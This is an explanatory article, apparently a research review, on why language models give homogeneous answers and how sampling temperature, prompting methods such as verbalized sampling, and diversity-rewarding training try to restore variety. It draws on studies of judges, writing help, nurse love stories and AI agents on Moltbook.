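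*Artificial Hivemind* also tested automatic judges. Twenty-five people rated each of 750 answers, and the judges' scores followed the average rating much less closely where people disagreed or where the answers were about equally good. Chance alone would produce some of this, since it accounts for more of the difference between nearly equal ratings. Even so, if people like five answers equally and the judge consistently scores one higher, a model trained on the judge's scores will learn to give that one.

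### Writing with a model's help

Concern about homogenization began with the writing people do with help from AI. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites two studies from 2024. In one, help from AI raised the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more similar. In the other, people who wrote essays with InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, produced less varied content. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, 2026) describes a brainstorming study in which 94% of the toy designs made with AI overlapped in concept, compared with none of those by people working alone.

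In one experiment, seeing AI-generated ideas made a group's ideas more different from each other, and a study of artists found that those who actively explored and filtered a model's output produced more novel work. Ghafouri (2026), in *The Variance Paradox*, suggests that AI could reduce variety within each field while making it easier to combine ideas from different fields. On this theory, variety falls at first, and new combinations follow only if people select and edit what the AI produces. This prediction still needs testing. If it is correct, whether AI reduces diversity would depend on whether one looks within fields or between them.

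### Why a higher temperature brings nonsense

Temperature is a setting that flattens the probabilities before each random draw:

new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1/*T*)

Raising the temperature is an imperfect fix for the sharpening caused by preference training, because temperature acts on single tokens and raising it makes bad tokens more likely along with good ones. In the example of the three jokes, a temperature of 3 would restore the original 50%, 30% and 20% if it acted on whole jokes.

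Suppose one good token has a probability of 90%, nine other good ones have 1% each, and 10,000 bad ones share the remaining 1%.

| Temperature | Favourite token | Nine other good tokens | Bad tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| 1.2 | 75.7% | 16.0% | 8.3% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 84.4% |

Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.2 makes the other good tokens nearly twice as common, but it makes the bad ones eight times as common. The chance of a bad token also grows with the length of the answer. If every token in a twenty-token answer had these probabilities, 82% of answers would contain no bad token at a temperature of 1, but only 18% at 1.2.

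Many systems discard the least likely tokens before picking one at random, which works well only if the good tokens rank above the bad ones. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, studied 14 models and found that they often don't. When a model had to name a US state, a cut-off in exactly the right place worked perfectly. In stories, good and bad continuations were mixed far down the list, so any cut-off either lost good ones or let in bad ones.

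One measure of diversity counts only valid answers, so nonsense can't increase it. It is the Hill number of those answers, with *q* at 1, divided by the number of valid answers that exist. A model asked to name a US state would score 1 if it named all fifty equally often and 0.02 if it always said Texas. The measure treats every valid answer as equally desirable, which suits a request for a random city. GPT-5.5 repeatedly answered that request with Valparaíso, Chile.

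### Asking differently

In verbalized sampling, the prompt requests several answers at once and the probability of each. A model trained to give typical answers will respond to "tell me a joke about coffee" with the most typical joke. If the prompt requests five jokes and their probabilities, the most typical response is a list of different jokes. Zhang, Yu and colleagues report that the method made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse by an embedding measure, and recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity.

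The remedy assumes that the right amount of variety is whatever the base model learned. When the model was prompted for US states, its probabilities closely matched how often each state's name appears in a large collection of training text. California therefore gets a bigger share than Wyoming, whereas each state would get one fiftieth under Banayeeanzade and colleagues' definition.

Asking for probabilities may not be necessary. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared it with asking only for all the answers, on questions with many valid answers. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers, it covered 92.8% of the possibilities without probabilities and 87.2% when it also had to state them. A smaller Llama model did slightly better with probabilities, covering 93.8% compared with 92.4% without them.

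In the *NoveltyBench* tests, telling a model to be original made little difference. Keeping its earlier answers in the conversation and asking for another worked much better, and gave the model something definite to differ from. All three models tested this way produced answers about as varied as the researchers' own.

Instructions seemed to work better for Schaeffer and colleagues, who told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery. One embedding measure, roughly the number of independent directions in which the answers vary, rose from 13.8 to 44.8. But the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could have been chance, though the most common idea did become less dominant. Whether the instruction worked depends largely on whether variety means varied language or varied ideas.

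### Rewarding variety in training

Developers can also change the training. In ordinary preference training, a model might write several answers to a prompt and learn to prefer the highest-scoring one to the lowest. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025), or DivPO, divides the answers by a quality threshold. It then uses the answer above the threshold that is least like the model's other answers as the example to follow, and the most ordinary answer below the threshold as the example to avoid.

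An answer therefore counts as diverse if it is good enough and unusual for this model. This definition could help someone who asks one model for ten ideas. It doesn't directly address different models giving the same answer, because the reference set doesn't include other models' answers.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) presents DARLING, a training method that combines quality and difference in meaning in a single reward. The researchers trained models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on 10,000 prompts from real conversations. DARLING beat the standard training method on both quality and diversity, and kept this advantage as they varied the temperature.

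This is good evidence that developers needn't always give up quality to get variety. But such a reward is only as good as its test for new meaning. The *NoveltyBench* classifier misjudges about one pair in five, and a model trained with a similar classifier might learn to reword old ideas in ways that the classifier mistakes for new ones.

### Love stories about a nurse

All these remedies leave it to the researchers to decide which differences count. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, argues that the people affected should decide, and proposes a framework that makes them say so. They list the features they care about and choose a way to score each answer from 0 to 1 on every feature. The model's default for a prompt is its average score on each. An individual answer's deviance is its typical distance from that default:

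deviance = √(average of (answer's score − default score)²)

Rios-Sialer tested this by asking Claude 3.5 Haiku for a short, realistic love story about a nurse. The features were whether the nurse was male, whether the nurse was female, and whether the couple were of different sexes or the same sex. Some stories had to continue from a supplied opening. Three language-model judges scored about 200 stories for each version, and the table gives the average scores as percentages.

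| Supplied opening | Male nurse | Female nurse | Different-sex couple | Same-sex couple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 | 72.6 | 99.0 | 0.0 |
| "At the altar, the nurse and" | 2.3 | 91.7 | 94.9 | 3.3 |
| The same, then "his partner" | 86.7 | 11.6 | 68.3 | 19.9 |
| The same, then "her partner" | 0.7 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 0.7 |
| The same, then "their partner" | 3.5 | 79.1 | 89.9 | 0.7 |

With no opening, a story about a woman who marries a man has a deviance of 0.14, and one about two men has a deviance of 0.93. Most real nurses are women, so a mostly female default isn't surprising, but male nurses and same-sex couples almost disappeared. Same-sex couples became much more common once the nurse was a man, although the opening didn't specify the partner's sex. In a few stories, the model used "his" to refer to a man who falls in love with a female nurse.

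The framework makes the choice of features visible, so other people can dispute it, but the framework can't detect sameness in a feature nobody listed. For example, Claude almost always named its female nurse Sarah, which none of the four scores measures. A model could balance men, women and couples perfectly and still tell the same story each time about a tired person coming home from a night shift. Rios-Sialer acknowledges that the choice of features is always opinionated and that who should make it is an open question. The test used one prompt on one older model.

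### Three kinds of novelty on Moltbook

Even with well-chosen features, researchers measuring variety must still decide what to compare each text with. Moltbook is a social network where only AI agents post, though people set the agents up and steer them. Lai and colleagues studied 30,076 agents that posted regularly between January and June 2026, and compared each agent's posts with three things: its other posts from the same week, the nearest posts by other agents, and the nearest posts by people on Reddit. They measured Reddit users in the same way. On their scale, identical posts are 0 apart and two unrelated Reddit posts are about 0.89 apart.

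| Average distance from | Moltbook agents | Reddit users |
|---|---|---|
| The author's own posts that week | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| The nearest posts by others on the same site | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| The nearest human posts on Reddit | 0.47 | 0.43 |

The agents were less varied than people and more like each other, but their posts were also further from human writing than a typical Reddit user's. Over their first four weeks, each agent's posts became steadily more alike, slightly more like other agents' posts, and slightly less like human writing. Novelty therefore fell by two of the measures and rose by the third.

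The measures also ranked individual agents differently. Agents with varied posts tended to differ from other agents, but 37% of the most varied fifth were not in the top fifth for differing from others. Distance from human writing had almost no relationship with either measure. One agent that wrote about investments had more varied posts than 98.8% of agents, but it differed from other agents only slightly more than average, and its posts were closer to human writing than most agents' posts.

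The agents' owners also wanted different things. In a survey of 53 owners, 69% of those whose agent's own posts varied more than average said they judged their agent partly on originality, compared with 39% of the rest. In interviews, the owner of the investment agent said he valued "a point I hadn't already thought about", while another preferred an agent that behaved as consistently as possible. The study can't establish that wanting originality produces it, since owners may also come to value what their agents already do well. Because the distances come from embeddings, they partly reflect topic, length and style. Moltbook posts may differ from Reddit posts simply because agents and people write about different things.

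### When one answer is right

Variety is a fault in some answers. If a model names three different capitals for Kenya, at least two are wrong, and a nurse checking a dose wants the same number every time. Rios-Sialer points out that safety training deliberately makes models alike in one respect, by reducing toxic answers as far as possible.

Even a factual question can allow varied answers. "Name one person who won the Fields Medal" has dozens of correct answers, yet GPT-4o named Maryam Mirzakhani in four of five examples. A model needs to estimate how many answers would be acceptable, and models can already do this fairly well. When GPT-4o sorted real prompts for *NoveltyBench* by whether they allowed varied answers, its labels matched human labels on 85 of 100.

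Questions of opinion are harder cases. When asked for the best car to get in 2023, GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five examples, while the eight researchers each named a different car. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues note that one person would probably repeat the same recommendation, while a group of people would suggest many cars. A model with millions of users could reasonably answer like one person or like a group.

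The conversation sometimes gives a clue about how much variety a user wants. A user who asks again after getting an answer probably wants something else, and one who asks for a single recommendation probably doesn't want a list of ten. A model can also recommend one car and mention two others that would suit different needs. But a model can't determine from a single conversation how many other people it has recommended a RAV4 to that day, so its developer has to decide whether that should matter.
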